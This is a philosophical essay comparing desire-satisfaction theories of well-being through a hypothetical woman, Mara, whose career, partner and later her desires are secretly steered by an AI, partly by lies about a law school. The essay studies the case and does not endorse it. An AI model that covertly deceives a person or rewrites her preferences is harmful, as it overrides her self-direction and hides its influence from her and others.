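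Suppose Mara wrongly believes that the law school was closed, that two employers never made her an offer, and that no stronger candidate applied for her job. If she has a separate desire, of strength 1, not to be wrong about each of these, her score falls from 10 to 7. Nell is right about the corresponding matters in her own life, so her score rises from 22 to 25.

Mara also wrongly believes that she directs her own life. Her desire not to be wrong about this is separate from her desire to direct her life. A woman who falsely suspected that an AI had picked her career would have chosen for herself but been mistaken about it. A desire theorist can therefore count both of Mara's frustrated desires without double counting.

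This part of the loss depends on her caring about the truth. Fehige and Wessels accept that people can probably lack such desires, in which case a false belief does no direct harm. They sketch an argument that nobody could lack them, because beliefs tend to track the facts and, if a tendency is a kind of desire, anyone who holds a false belief desires not to hold it. But they don't defend this argument, because it relies on crude accounts of belief and desire. They also don't want a firmer basis for respecting the truth, because they think valuing it apart from anyone's desires or welfare would make an idol of it. An objective-list theorist who counts knowledge as a good will disagree.

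### Adding up desires or asking about the whole life

If a life's value is the total of its satisfied desires minus its frustrated ones, enough small conveniences can make up for the steering. Suppose the AI also makes sure that Mara's bus is on time, her café has a free table and her parcels arrive when she wants them. If such things add 13 points over her life, her total rises to 23, which is higher than Nell's.

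Parfit thought that adding up desires goes wrong in cases like this. He imagined injecting you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. You always have a supply, and the injections are neither pleasant nor painful. The daily satisfactions would easily outweigh your wish not to be an addict, so a summing theory implies that he has made you better off. Parfit found this implausible, and preferred to count only global desires, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. On that view the addiction makes you worse off, because you would prefer a life without it.

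Applying this to Mara means asking which life she would prefer if she knew the facts. We can't rely on her actual contentment with her life as a whole, because she wrongly believes she chose that life. Shown her original life and Nell's in full, she would presumably pick Nell's, which has everything she wants from her own and self-direction too. She might well pick Nell's even if the punctual buses were added to her own. So the two methods agree about the original pair but can disagree once the AI offers compensation.

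Heathwood defends summing and argues that Parfit's case depends on the word "addiction". On Parfit's own account of pleasure, an experience is pleasant if you strongly want it while you are having it, so the injections would be pleasant. The drug would be like a harmless morning coffee you have come to crave. A person with a strict religious upbringing may wish that she didn't have certain innocent pleasures, but that wish needn't outweigh the pleasures. Someone who prefers summing could say the same of Mara's desire for self-direction if it is weak enough. Heathwood also points out that people who live in the moment may have no desires about their lives as a whole, though their lives can still go well.

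Whole-life preferences have another weakness, which Heathwood illustrates with a case from Overvold. A father with a large life insurance policy takes his own life, making it look like an accident, so that his four sons can go to college. He knows what each alternative would bring, and he prefers the life that ends early. A theory that ranks lives only by informed preference implies that he did what was best for himself, even though he plainly sacrificed himself for his sons.

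Something similar could happen with Mara. Suppose that, knowing everything, she would choose a lonely and jobless life over a steered one because she believes that free people owe it to one another to resist hidden control. A whole-life theory of this kind implies that the lonely life is better for her. Adding up her separate desires instead gives the lonely life −8 − 8 + 6 = −10 and the steered life 10, which fits the natural description of her choice as a sacrifice.

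## Whether a desire counts only if its holder knows the outcome

Mara's standard score of 10 rests on two assumptions that some desire theorists reject. The first is that a desire can affect a person's well-being even if she doesn't know how it turned out. The second is that a frustrated desire makes her worse off, though it may only fail to make her better off. A theorist who rejects the first assumption can give Mara 22, the same score as Nell.

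### Believing that you have what you want

Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, defended a theory he called subjective desire satisfactionism, on which what matters is whether a person believes she has what she wants:

benefit = D(O) and she believes that O

harm = D(O) and she believes that not-O

Stronger desires again count for more. Mara believes she has rewarding work, a loving partner and control of her own life, so she scores 8 + 8 + 6 = 22, the same as Nell.

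The theory easily handles Parfit's example of the stranger. Parfit never comes to believe that the man has recovered, so the recovery doesn't benefit Parfit. The theory gets this result without having to separate desires about one's own life from other desires. Heathwood welcomes this because he thinks many of those other desires matter to well-being too.

It is also a form of hedonism, because Heathwood equates taking pleasure in something with wanting it while believing that you have it. He tests this on a bowl of Froot Loops, a sugary cereal he had loved as a child. He wanted it, got it and hated it, so he seems to have got what he wanted without any pleasure. But he stopped wanting the taste as soon as it was in his mouth, so he never wanted it while believing he was getting it. If he is right about pleasure, we should expect the tie between Mara and Nell.

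The results are odder when someone wrongly believes that an AI has been running her life. If Nell becomes convinced of this, her score falls to 8 + 8 − 6 = 10, while Mara, whom an AI really has steered, stays on 22. On the standard theory, Nell would score 22 and Mara 10. Heathwood accepts that deceived people can have high well-being. He thinks we judge their lives unfavourably because they do badly on other scales, such as dignity or achievement. For anyone who disagrees, he sketches a revision on which a satisfaction is worth more if the belief is true. If a satisfaction involving a false belief counted for half as much, Mara would score 8 + 8 + 3 = 19.

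### Knowing that you have it

Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, defends the awareness requirement, the claim that a satisfied desire benefits a person only if she is aware that it is satisfied. He uses "awareness" to mean a conscious form of knowledge. Nobody can know something false, so on his view Mara gains nothing from her false belief that she directs her own life. She gains 8 from her work and 8 from her partner, for a total of 16, or less if her frustrated desire also counts against her.

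Forrester mainly objects that Heathwood's theory makes self-deception a good way to improve your life. On that theory, an AI could benefit Mara just as much by persuading her that a cold partner loved her as by finding her a loving one. Forrester calls the result "ersatz well-being".

He doesn't think true belief is enough either. Someone might decide, without evidence, that all her desires had come true, and happen to be right about a few she had previously doubted. It would be strange if this improved her life.

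Requiring knowledge could affect Nell too. Suppose AIs secretly steer almost everyone in her town and missed her only because of a clerical error. She truly believes that she runs her own life, but she would believe it just as firmly if it were false, so she probably doesn't know it. If she doesn't, she too gets only 16, and widespread steering would make life worse even for the people it missed.

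Forrester supports the awareness requirement with several cases. In one, a writer in a repressive country has a friend smuggle his manuscript abroad. The book comes out and readers love it, but he never finds out. Forrester thinks the writer gains nothing, for the same reason that Parfit gains nothing from the stranger's cure. Parfit explained the stranger's case by saying that the desire wasn't about his own life. If Forrester is right, that explanation is wrong, because the writer's desire is about his own life and he still gains nothing.

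In another case, the twins Ann and Beth both want their town to refurbish its park. The work is under way, but only Ann knows, and Forrester judges her better off. He then imagines someone who has everything she wants but believes she has none of it. She is miserable every day, yet the standard theory seems to imply that she is perfectly well off.

He also imagines someone offering you a dollar to forget that your desires have come true. If knowing adds nothing to the benefit, you should gladly take the money, but most people wouldn't.

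These cases are not equally persuasive. Many desire theorists would disagree about the author. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, says that if you want people to listen to your music and love it, it seems good for you that they do, even if you never find out. He adds that desire theorists usually count this as a strength of their view. Heathwood argues that nobody can be miserable without a frustrated desire, such as the desire to feel better, so the miserable person may not be possible as described. And people might refuse the dollar just because they want to know how their lives are going.

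More fundamentally, the cases are hard to apply to Mara because the author and Beth have what they want without knowing it, while Mara lacks what she wants and thinks she has it. Since she lacks self-direction, the standard theory already gives her no benefit from it. An awareness requirement changes her score only if it also applies to harms, so that a frustrated desire can't hurt her until she learns that it is frustrated.

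Forrester applies his requirement only to benefits, and he says that "one can be badly-off but believe that one is well-off". But one of his examples suggests that harm also depends on what the person knows. Lois Lane wants to kiss Superman and wants just as strongly not to kiss Clark Kent, without realising that they are the same man. Forrester thinks she is well off after the kiss and becomes worse off when she learns who it was. Mara stays at 16 if harm requires discovery in this way, and drops to 10 if it doesn't.

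### A further desire to know

The philosopher Xiang Yu, whose view Forrester discusses, explains such cases without any awareness requirement. People who want something usually also want to know that they have it. Beth has the refurbished park she wanted but doesn't know it, so one of her desires is still frustrated.

This explanation leaves Mara further behind Nell. Suppose that, for each of the three things they want, both also have a desire of strength 1 to know that they have it. Nell knows she has all three, so her score rises from 22 to 25. Mara knows she has the work and partner she wants, but she can't know that she directs her own life, because she doesn't. Her score rises only from 10 to 11 (10 + 1 + 1 − 1). The gap between them therefore grows from 12 points to 14, whereas counting only the harms a person is aware of would shrink it to 6.

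Forrester objects by imagining two copies of Parfit in different universes. Each hopes that the number of atoms in his universe is prime and wants to know whether it is. The number is prime in only one universe, and neither man ever finds out. If the hope has strength 10 and the desire to know has strength 1, the lucky Parfit scores 10 − 1 = 9 and the unlucky one −10 − 1 = −11. Forrester finds it incredible that their well-being could differ so much. Yu suggests that we mistake a small amount of well-being for none, but Forrester replies that this works only when the desire to know is much stronger than the hope. With the strengths reversed, the scores are −9 and −11, which are at least close. But he thinks desires to know are usually the weaker ones.

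A desire theorist can avoid this result by excluding desires about atoms, as Parfit's Success Theory does. Forrester's other objections are harder to answer. If every desire came with a desire to know whether it was satisfied, that second desire would come with a third, and so on, so each of us would have infinitely many desires. If only some desires come with a desire to know, there could be creatures that have no desires of that kind. He imagines a dog that wants its owner to be home while the owner is hiding in the bathroom. The dog has no concept of knowledge, so it can't want to know that she is home, yet it seems no better off until it finds her. Yu's defenders might answer that the dog wants her company, which it doesn't have. That is plausible for dogs, but it wouldn't help with every creature that can want things without thinking about knowledge.

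### Missing a gain and suffering a loss

Mara scores 10 if the frustration takes 6 points away from her, and 16 if it only leaves her without the 6 points that Nell gains. Philosophers call something a robust bad if it lowers a person's well-being rather than merely failing to raise it. Pain is a robust bad, while the absence of pleasure is not.

Shelly Kagan doubts that the frustration of a desire is a robust bad. If someone wants something and it doesn't happen, they miss an improvement in their well-being. But they would also miss that improvement if the thing happened and they didn't want it, and nobody would call that a harm. Kagan asks why the first case should be any worse.

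Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, replies with an example of two people on a cloudy day. One doesn't care about the weather, so the clouds don't affect her well-being. The other wants sunshine and seems worse off. If she is, she is below neutral, and something must be positively bad for her. Kelley, in *What Should the Desire Theorist Say About Ill-Being?*, gives a reason for treating Kagan's two cases differently. Whether something happens matters to you if you want it, but may not matter to you at all if you don't.

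We can similarly compare Mara with a steered woman who has the same work and partner but never cared who ran her life. This other woman scores 16. If frustration is a robust bad, Mara is worse off than this other woman only because Mara has a wish that the AI has frustrated.

But Heathwood's example may be persuasive partly because people can usually see the clouds. If both of his people were in a windowless room, and the one who wants sunshine believed the sun was out, it would be much less obvious that she is worse off than the one who doesn't care. A reader who still thinks she is worse off has a reason to put Mara on 10. A reader who has changed their mind was probably responding to disappointment, which Mara never feels.

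### Frustration and aversion

Even if desire theorists need a robust bad, it doesn't have to be frustration. On the frustration view, the basic bad is wanting something that is not the case. On the aversion view, it is being averse to something that is the case. With A(O) meaning that she is averse to O:

frustration view: D(O) and not-O

aversion view: A(O) and O

If desires and aversions are only dispositions to act, a desire for sun and an aversion to clouds are the same thing, because anyone disposed to make the sun come out is disposed to get rid of the clouds. Mara then scores 10 on both views. But if a desire is a felt attraction and an aversion a felt repulsion, a person can have one without the other.

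Heathwood illustrates the difference with a very simple animal that tastes something foul and recoils from it. The animal can't think about things that aren't happening, so it can't want the taste to be absent. It is still averse to the taste, and the taste is surely bad for it. Frustrated desire therefore can't be the only bad. It could still be a bad alongside getting what one is averse to. In that case, if Mara had an aversion to steering of strength 6, she would lose 6 points twice and score 16 − 6 − 6 = 4. Heathwood suspects that this counts the same misfortune twice.

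To separate the frustration of a desire from the disappointment it can cause, Heathwood imagines a beer lover on a train who hears a rumour that the company is giving away free Belhaven beer. The passenger would love one, but he isn't at all disappointed when the rumour proves false. Heathwood's first reaction is that the passenger is still slightly worse off than someone with no interest in beer, which would make frustration bad in itself.

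He changes his mind after thinking about the tag in his shirt. He dislikes feeling it against his neck, but when he doesn't feel it, he is no better off than someone who doesn't mind shirt tags. If escaping something you are averse to isn't a positive good, then perhaps missing something you want isn't a positive bad. He tentatively favours the aversion view, but says the question is still open.

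Mara's score on the aversion view depends on her attitude to steering. If she sees running her own life as the passenger sees the free beer, as a welcome extra she wouldn't mind missing, she scores 16. If she has an aversion of strength 6 to secret steering, she scores 10. Her aversion needn't match the strength of her desire to run her own life. With an aversion of 3, she would score 13.

Timothy Schroeder's observation, cited by Kelley, suggests a way to tell whether someone is averse to being secretly steered. If you want Adam to be on time, you are delighted when he is, but if you are averse to his being late, you are relieved. If an inspector searched Nell's life for hidden steering and told her there was none, she would probably be relieved. If Mara would have felt the same relief before her AI began steering her, she has the aversion.

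### Whether a harm has to bother her

Kelley argues that desire theorists should, by their own standards, reject the frustration view. He thinks those who accept the resonance constraint should also accept its counterpart for harms, which he calls the dissonance constraint. Under this constraint, nothing is basically bad for a person unless she has a negative attitude towards it.

Kelley's main example is Jason, who has always wanted to be an architect but has realised he lacks the talent. Kelley thinks that if Jason is at peace with this, he has missed a benefit but suffered no positive harm. The same goes for someone who is content with a decent bottle of wine but would prefer a more expensive one. The frustration view implies that both suffer a harm that doesn't bother them at all. Heathwood wonders whether the constraint begs the question, and someone who thinks frustration is bad in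 itself has little reason to grant it.

Jason knows that he will never be an architect, and the drinker knows what is in the glass. They have considered what they are missing and don't mind. The steering doesn't bother Mara because she doesn't know about it, so their cases don't show that it can't be bad for her. Kelley never discusses anyone in her position.

His definitions still cover Mara. The dissonance constraint requires a negative attitude towards the bad thing, and on the aversion view a person's well-being is lower whenever something she is averse to is the case. Neither requires her to know about it. If Mara has a standing aversion to secret steering and an AI is secretly steering her, she meets both conditions and scores 10.

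A standing aversion may not be enough. Kelley prefers to count only aversions that involve real feelings of distaste, and Mara may go for years without feeling any about steering. But people can be repelled by things they don't believe are happening to them, as Heathwood is by the shirt tag when he can't feel it. Suppose Mara watches a film in which a machine secretly manages a town, and she shudders at the idea of living like that. She is then repelled by something that is already true of her own life. If only such moments count, and they make up a tenth of the time, her loss is 0.6 and her score is 15.4.

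Kelley might still resist, since he keeps asking how something could be bad for a person who isn't bothered by it. But to exclude Mara's case, he would have to add a requirement that she believe the bad thing is happening. His examples don't support that requirement, because everyone in them knows the facts.

### The wishes of the dead

The debate about posthumous harm is another test of whether frustrating a desire is enough to harm its holder, because the dead can't be aware of anything. Zed wants to be cremated, but his family buries him. On the standard theory, this frustrates his desire and is therefore bad for him. According to Heathwood's *Posthumous Harm* (2025), the most important argument for this result starts from harms that living people never notice, such as an undiscovered betrayal, and extends them to the dead. Joel Feinberg and David Boonin both argue this way.

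The extension makes it hard to say when Zed is harmed, because he no longer exists when his family buries him. In the 1970s Feinberg said that the harm befell Zed's interests, but he later dropped this idea because it treated each interest as a little person. He came to think that the burial makes it true that Zed was already worse off while he was alive and wanted cremation. Choo notes Douglas Portmore's objection that letting later events determine how well off someone was earlier has other counterintuitive results.

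Zed also no longer has the desire when his family frustrates it, much as Ellie no longer wanted rock music by the time of her party.

Neither difficulty applies to Mara, because she is alive and still has her desire. So a desire theorist can deny that the burial harms Zed and still think that the steering harms Mara. Someone who thinks the burial does harm Zed has accepted that a frustrated desire can be bad for a person who never learns of it.

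### Mara's score on each view

The scores below assume that Nell knows she runs her own life and that any aversion to steering has a strength of 6.

| View | Mara | Nell |
|---|---|---|
| Standard theory with the frustration view | 10 | 22 |
| Heathwood's subjective version: believing is enough | 22 | 22 |
| Forrester's awareness requirement, if unnoticed frustration does no harm | 16 | 22 |
| Forrester's awareness requirement, if unnoticed frustration is bad | 10 | 22 |
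| Standard theory plus desires to know, each of strength 1 | 11 | 25 |
| Frustration is only a missed gain | 16 | 22 |
| Aversion view, if Mara is not averse to steering | 16 | 22 |
| Aversion view, if a standing aversion counts | 10 | 22 |
| Aversion view, if only felt aversion counts, a tenth of the time | 15.4 | 22 |
| Frustration and aversion both count | 4 | 22 |

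## Desires produced by the steering itself

Mara's scores so far assume that the AI leaves her three desires alone. But it could also raise her score by changing her desires, without giving her any more of what she wanted. Suppose that over several months it gets her to stop caring who runs her life. She no longer has a frustrated desire, so her standard score rises from 8 + 8 − 6 = 10 to 8 + 8 = 16.

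Then it gives her five new desires, each of strength 4. She comes to want its morning greeting, its daily puzzle, a particular brand of tea, a weekly quiz and an evening walk along a route it suggests. The AI can supply all five at almost no cost, and it never fails to:

8 + 8 + (5 × 4) = 36

Nell is still on 22. A simple desire theory therefore implies that Mara is now 14 points better off than Nell, and that the AI has done her a great deal of good. (The new satisfactions presumably bring new pleasures, so the two lives no longer feel the same either.)

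An AI might do this without anyone planning it. Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that a system built only to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that a system which satisfies preferences of its own making is shaping people rather than serving them. A desire theorist could reply that it may be doing both. A teacher who gets a child to love music shapes her and probably does her good. Anyone who thinks the AI hasn't helped Mara needs to explain what is wrong with her new desires.

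### Whole-life desires

Parfit's daily injections raise much the same problem, because they give the addict a long run of strong desires and satisfy every one. Parfit rejected the proposal to ignore any desire a person would prefer not to have, because it would imply that great pain can't be bad for the person suffering it. Someone in great pain has a very strong desire not to be in that state, and she would prefer not to have that desire.

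He preferred to count only global desires. These give the answer he wanted because the addict would prefer not to become addicted and, once addicted, would prefer to be cured. Mara's case could go the same way. If she enjoys the tea and the puzzles but wishes her life didn't revolve around them, a global theory counts that wish and not the 20 points. However, an AI that can remove her desire for self-direction can presumably remove this wish too. Once she prefers the life she has, a global theory gives her no ground for complaint, so it helps her only if the AI changes her smaller desires and leaves her global ones alone.

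But Mara's being glad of her life doesn't prove that it is the better one. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, where he would never regret either choice. If a lack of regret showed which choice was better, each evening would be better than the other. He concludes that we have to consider the preferences he would have in each alternative, and how strong they would be. This is a problem for anyone hoping to show that Mara has lost out, since the satisfaction of her desires after the change scores 36 points.

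Heathwood defends this way of comparing lives, and calls it the Same-World approach, a label he takes from Eden Lin. Each possible life is judged by the desires the person would have while living it. The alternative, the Actual-World approach, judges every possible life by the desires she actually has. The two approaches draw on different cells of this table, which assumes that a life like Nell's contains none of the AI's five treats:

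| | A life like Nell's | The steered life with planted desires |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by Mara's original three desires | 8 + 8 + 6 = 22 | 8 + 8 − 6 = 10 |
| Judged by her desires after the change | 8 + 8 − 20 = −4 | 8 + 8 + 20 = 36 |

Nell's life is much better judged by her original desires and much worse judged by her new ones. The Same-World approach compares 22 with 36 and favours the steering.

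Heathwood accepts the corresponding result when a billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a pill that makes you want them. He thinks the new life would be better for you, though he wouldn't consider accepting the offer himself. He doesn't think refusing would be irrational, but he leaves open what would make it rational. He objects to the Actual-World approach because its verdict depends on what you choose. If you refuse, the new life would have been worse for you, but if you accept, it is better for you, because your actual desires are then the ones the pill gave you. On this approach, an AI could make steering Mara beneficial to her just by doing it.

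Economists face the same difficulty. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) describes one agent harming another by altering the process that generates her preferences, rather than by changing prices or what she receives. The paper's formal model then needs a "welfare selector", a rule that decides which of her possible preferences count. That rule can't be derived from mathematics alone, so desire theorists have looked for it in what a better-informed Mara would want.

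### What an informed Mara would want

An idealised desire is one a person would have if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by whether they would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his term for repeatedly and vividly bringing the relevant facts to mind. Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* summarises Peter Railton's slightly different view, that something is good for a person if a fully rational and fully informed version of her would want her actual self to desire it.

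Suppose Mara spends a month thinking about how the AI gave her a passion for its puzzles. She may well feel sick at the sight of them and want her independence back. If so, Brandt's test removes the 20 points for the planted desires and restores her frustrated desire for independence, so her score returns to 10.

But Mara may keep her desires even after she learns how the AI produced them. Information can undermine a desire that rests on a mistake, such as wanting tea because the AI told her it prevents heart disease. It may not change a taste that the AI built up through repetition and well-timed praise. A man who learns that he likes jazz only because his first girlfriend played it doesn't usually stop liking jazz. If Mara hears the whole story and still wants to do her puzzles, her planted desires pass the test and she keeps her 36 points.

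In Railton's version, the informed Mara advises her uninformed self, who loves the puzzles and would miss them. The informed Mara could detest what the AI did and still want her uninformed self to keep enjoying the puzzles.

The answer also depends on which Mara receives the information. If the twenty-year-old who wanted to travel is told everything, she will probably reject the steering, but the thirty-five-year-old it has shaped may not. *On the limits of idealized values* lists several procedures philosophers have used to idealise desires, among them full information, vivid imaginative acquaintance with the facts, and a long process of reflection or even negotiation between different perspectives. There is no reason to expect these procedures to agree about Mara. A theorist who picks one because it lets the twenty-year-old decide has already assumed that her judgement should prevail over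 the older woman's.

Connie Rosati made two more general objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. One is that an ideal adviser may care about things the actual person doesn't. The adviser needs empathy to understand how it hurts people to have their faults pointed out. If the person she is advising has none, the adviser's wishes may mean no more to that person than a chocolate-lover's order means to someone who hates chocolate. Likewise, after the change, Mara's informed self may prize self-direction, but Mara doesn't, and telling her that she is badly off without it seems to violate the resonance constraint.

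Railton can reply that his constraint covers more than Mara's present tastes. In the passage that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes, he asks what a person would find compelling "at least if he were rational and aware". This reply preserves consistency, but it loses some of the constraint's appeal, which was the thought that we can't benefit Mara with something that will never interest her.

Rosati's other objection is that there may be no such adviser. To compare a life of sympathy with a life of obtuseness, someone would need to appreciate both fully, but normal people can appreciate either one only if they are already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own, and so no basis for preferring one. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments apply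 to *full* information, and suggests asking instead what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing.

Limiting the adviser to what the person could have known may be sensible in ordinary cases, but it doesn't help in Mara's. Nobody ever finds out about the AI, and by hypothesis Mara couldn't, so her adviser wouldn't know about the steering either and would have no reason to object to the puzzles.

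Some desire theorists think they don't need to idealise desires. Theorists usually idealise because people fail to want things they would love if they tried them. Heathwood's example is an unfamiliar cuisine that you have no wish to taste but would love. The Same-World approach already implies that you should try it, because it counts the intense desire you would have while eating. Lin has similarly argued that subjectivists needn't idealise. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, also defends the unidealised theory, and sees no reason to discount a desire merely because a false belief caused it. The AI's lie about the law school pushed Mara towards teaching, but she now loves teaching for itself. Her pleasure in a good lesson doesn't depend on what she believes about law school admissions, so it would be odd to say that the lesson didn't benefit her.

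### Excluding desires because of where they came from

If information won't reliably remove the planted desires, a theorist might exclude them because of their origin. The best-known discussion of suspect origins is Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides he never wanted them. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn 2011) defines adaptive preference formation as the unconscious altering of our preferences in light of the options we have. L. W. Sumner, whose theory is about satisfaction with one's life rather than desire, likewise discounts satisfaction a person has only because someone manipulated her.

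Unlike the fox, who gives up the grapes because he can't have them, Mara had no disappointment to adapt to, because she believed all along that she ran her own life. Colburn's explanation of what is wrong with adaptive preferences fits her better. He thinks they involve covert influence, which works only if the person is unaware of it, and so are not preferences she has settled on for herself. Whether Mara's fondness for the puzzles fits this description depends on whether it would survive her learning where it came from.

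Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues against replacing the desires of people who have adapted to oppression with the ones they would have under better conditions. Philosophers often propose this because such people may want very little, but Lemaire argues that an ordinary subjectivist theory can explain why their well-being shouldn't be limited to getting the little they want. A Same-World theorist can give a similar explanation. A woman who has learned to want only 5 points' worth of things, and gets them, is worse off than she would be in a freer life where she wanted and got 20. But this explanation works because the oppressed woman's desires have shrunk. Mara's have multiplied, so the same comparison implies that she is better off with the steering than without it.

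Excluding desires by origin also corrects less of the steering's effect on Mara's score than it seems to. Without the five planted desires, her score falls from 36 to 16, not to 10, because the AI also removed one of her desires. A rule about which of her present desires to ignore can't restore it.

The rule can also leave out too much. Suppose the AI had made Mara long for its approval and then withheld it, so that she spent her evenings in misery. If planted desires don't count, her frustration doesn't count either. This objection resembles Parfit's about pain. A theorist could count planted desires only when they are frustrated, but would then have to explain why frustration and satisfaction should be treated differently.

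### Every desire has a history

Nell's desires had causes too. Perhaps her parents praised her whenever she dressed herself, and her school taught her to admire people who thought for themselves. She didn't agree to any of it. If desires caused by other people count for nothing, Nell loses her 6 points for self-direction and probably most of her other points.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, gather considerable evidence that this is normal for human preferences. After a difficult choice, people tend to value what they picked more and what they rejected less. They favour a medical treatment when told how many patients survive it and turn against it when told how many die, though the outcomes are the same. Kanwal and Tran conclude that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so the task is to decide which influences are acceptable.

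Several tests might separate Mara's history from Nell's, and each has trouble with some ordinary case:

- A desire could be suspect if someone concealed how it arose. But parents don't usually tell a four-year-old that they are leaving picture books around to make her a reader, and her later love of reading seems none the worse for it.
- It could be suspect if the person would object on learning its history. This is close to some historical accounts of autonomy, but as with Brandt's test, a thorough AI could make sure that Mara wouldn't object.
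- It could be suspect if an injustice produced it. Enoch, in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, holds that a preference isn't autonomous if injustice played the right sort of role in causing it.

Enoch's test gives the right result for the picture books, and probably for Mara too, if secretly rewriting someone's desires is an injustice. But he is concerned with autonomy and whether a person's consent is morally effective, and the test gives strange results when applied to well-being. A woman might acquire exactly Mara's new desires through a harmless glitch in her brain. Nobody has wronged her, so her satisfactions count and she scores 36, while Mara, who wants and gets the same things, scores 16. A wrong can affect what others owe Mara, but it is harder to see how it stops her cup of tea from being good for her.

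*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones that it might ignore. A change is legitimate, for instance, when people are still learning what they think and their later decisions reflect well-formed preferences. This test is reasonable for someone working through a series of dilemmas, but when an AI has shaped a person's preferences, whether they are well-formed is the point in dispute.

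Kanwal and Tran offer five constraints instead. An AI should not set a person's immediate wants against her deeper values. It should leave her endorsing how things went, limit how far and how fast it shifts her preferences, avoid increasing the factual errors that her preferences rest on, and keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. The first two offer Mara little protection. Taking away her wish for self-direction might reduce the conflict among her desires, and her endorsement is measured by the preferences she has at the end, which the AI has chosen. The limit on influence is more useful. It applies to the difference between her preferences and those she would have had under some baseline. If we simply add up the changes in strength, the AI has moved her by 6 + 20 = 26, which a limit of 10 would have ruled out. The rule about factual error would forbid the lie about the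 law school, but might allow the AI to instill a taste without telling her anything false.

These are constraints on what an AI may do to people, and Kanwal and Tran treat well-being as a separate thing that the system has to estimate. So a desire theorist could accept all five and still think that Mara scores 36. Ruan's argument in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) does concern how well Mara's life goes. She argues that satisfying an induced preference isn't equivalent to the flourishing that comes with an informed commitment that a person endorses on reflection and can revise. That would explain why the puzzles are a poor substitute for self-direction. But Ruan bases her claim on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which holds that what matters is what people are really able to do and be. She counts agency as part of value whether or not anyone desires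 it. A desire theorist who accepted this would have a good answer to the problem about Mara's desires, but would have to give up the desire theory.

### Counting the desires she had before

Desire theorists can also give special standing to the desires Mara had when the AI began steering her. St. Jules defends such a view in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, using a modified version of a case from Richard Arneson. In it, Arneson is happily married and devoted to his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would make him abandon all of these and read about science for the rest of his life. He would understand his situation correctly and be more satisfied than before on every measure, including his preferences about his life as a whole.

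If satisfaction is all that matters, Arneson should take the pill. John Rawls complained that such theories treat us as "bare persons", ready to drop any attachment or loyalty for a more satisfying life. St. Jules thinks that if Arneson would rather keep his attachments, the pill is worse for him, because the only attitudes in favour of it are ones it would create.

One objection is that people often wrongly neglect their future attitudes. A young man who refuses to save for his old age, for example, is mistaken about his own good. St. Jules replies that the young man will grow old whatever he decides, whereas Arneson will never have the attitudes the pill would give him unless he takes it, so refusing it doesn't neglect any future self. Another objection is that forcing the pill on Arneson would be wrong even if it made him better off. St. Jules finds this unsatisfying and asks what purpose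 such a prohibition serves if it stops us from doing what is better for him.

The resulting theories are called preference-affecting views. They favour satisfying the preferences people have, but are neutral about creating new preferences in order to satisfy them. Applied to Mara, they give the planted desires no positive weight and keep the frustrated one:

8 + 8 − 6 + (5 × 0) = 10

Unlike Brandt's test, this reply undoes both of the AI's changes regardless of how Mara would react to learning about them. St. Jules mentions, but doesn't favour, a compromise that would let new satisfactions count if they were large enough. A simple model of this compromise gives them a reduced weight, *w*. Mara then scores 10 + 20*w* and overtakes Nell only if *w* is greater than 0.6.

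This neutrality has drawbacks. Heathwood's diner would love the unfamiliar cuisine but has no desire for it now, so a strict preference-affecting view seems to imply that trying it wouldn't benefit her. Defenders of the view can answer that she already wants to enjoy her meals, and the new dish would satisfy that desire. Perhaps the child who learns to love music already wanted to have fun. But Mara may already want to have fun too, in which case the puzzles do benefit her to some extent.

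People also change their minds without interference, and their old desires normally stop counting. At twenty, Mara wanted to spend her thirties travelling. If she had simply lost interest, it would be hard to believe that staying at home was bad for her. *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires* (Asker 2024) examines cases where a desire changes before the time it is about. It starts from a proposal by David Boonin, who points out that many desires are conditional on the person still having them. Someone who wants to travel in her thirties usually means "if I still want to". If she no longer wants to, the desire lapses and is neither satisfied nor frustrated.

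The desire to direct your own life is less likely to be conditional on your continuing to have it. If it were, it would give no protection against someone who set out to remove it. It looks more like the desire in Asker's example of a Buddhist who wants to remain one in old age even if she loses her faith. Boonin thinks that when such an unconditional desire changes and then goes unmet, this harms the person's life as a whole, though not the part that remains.

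Asker doubts that this goes far enough, because it still lets a desire count against someone who has freely given it up. Andy wants one poem read at his eightieth birthday party, then after careful thought decides on another. A stroke leaves him unable to have any desires about poetry, and his family reads the second poem. Surely they chose correctly, and his earlier desire for the first poem no longer counts. Asker therefore distinguishes abandoning a desire, which involves changing one's mind, from losing it involuntarily, as Andy lost his desire for the second poem. Asker defends the principle that frustrating a desire harms a person if she doesn't abandon it before the time it is about.

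Mara's case falls somewhere between Andy's second thoughts and his stroke. The AI chose her reading and music and praised her at the right moments, and her desires gradually changed. Asker counts even a subconscious change of mind as abandoning a desire, and acknowledges that outside causes affect nearly all our desires. If Mara changed her mind, the principle leaves open whether she was harmed, since Asker offers it only as a sufficient condition for harm. If the AI's influence was more like the stroke, her old desire for self-direction still counts. The stroke seems the better comparison if the AI conditioned her, and a change of mind seems the better description if it gave her real considerations that she found convincing. Asker also mentions that a theorist may want to exclude artificially formed desires, which would resolve the puzzles, but doesn't specify which desires those are.

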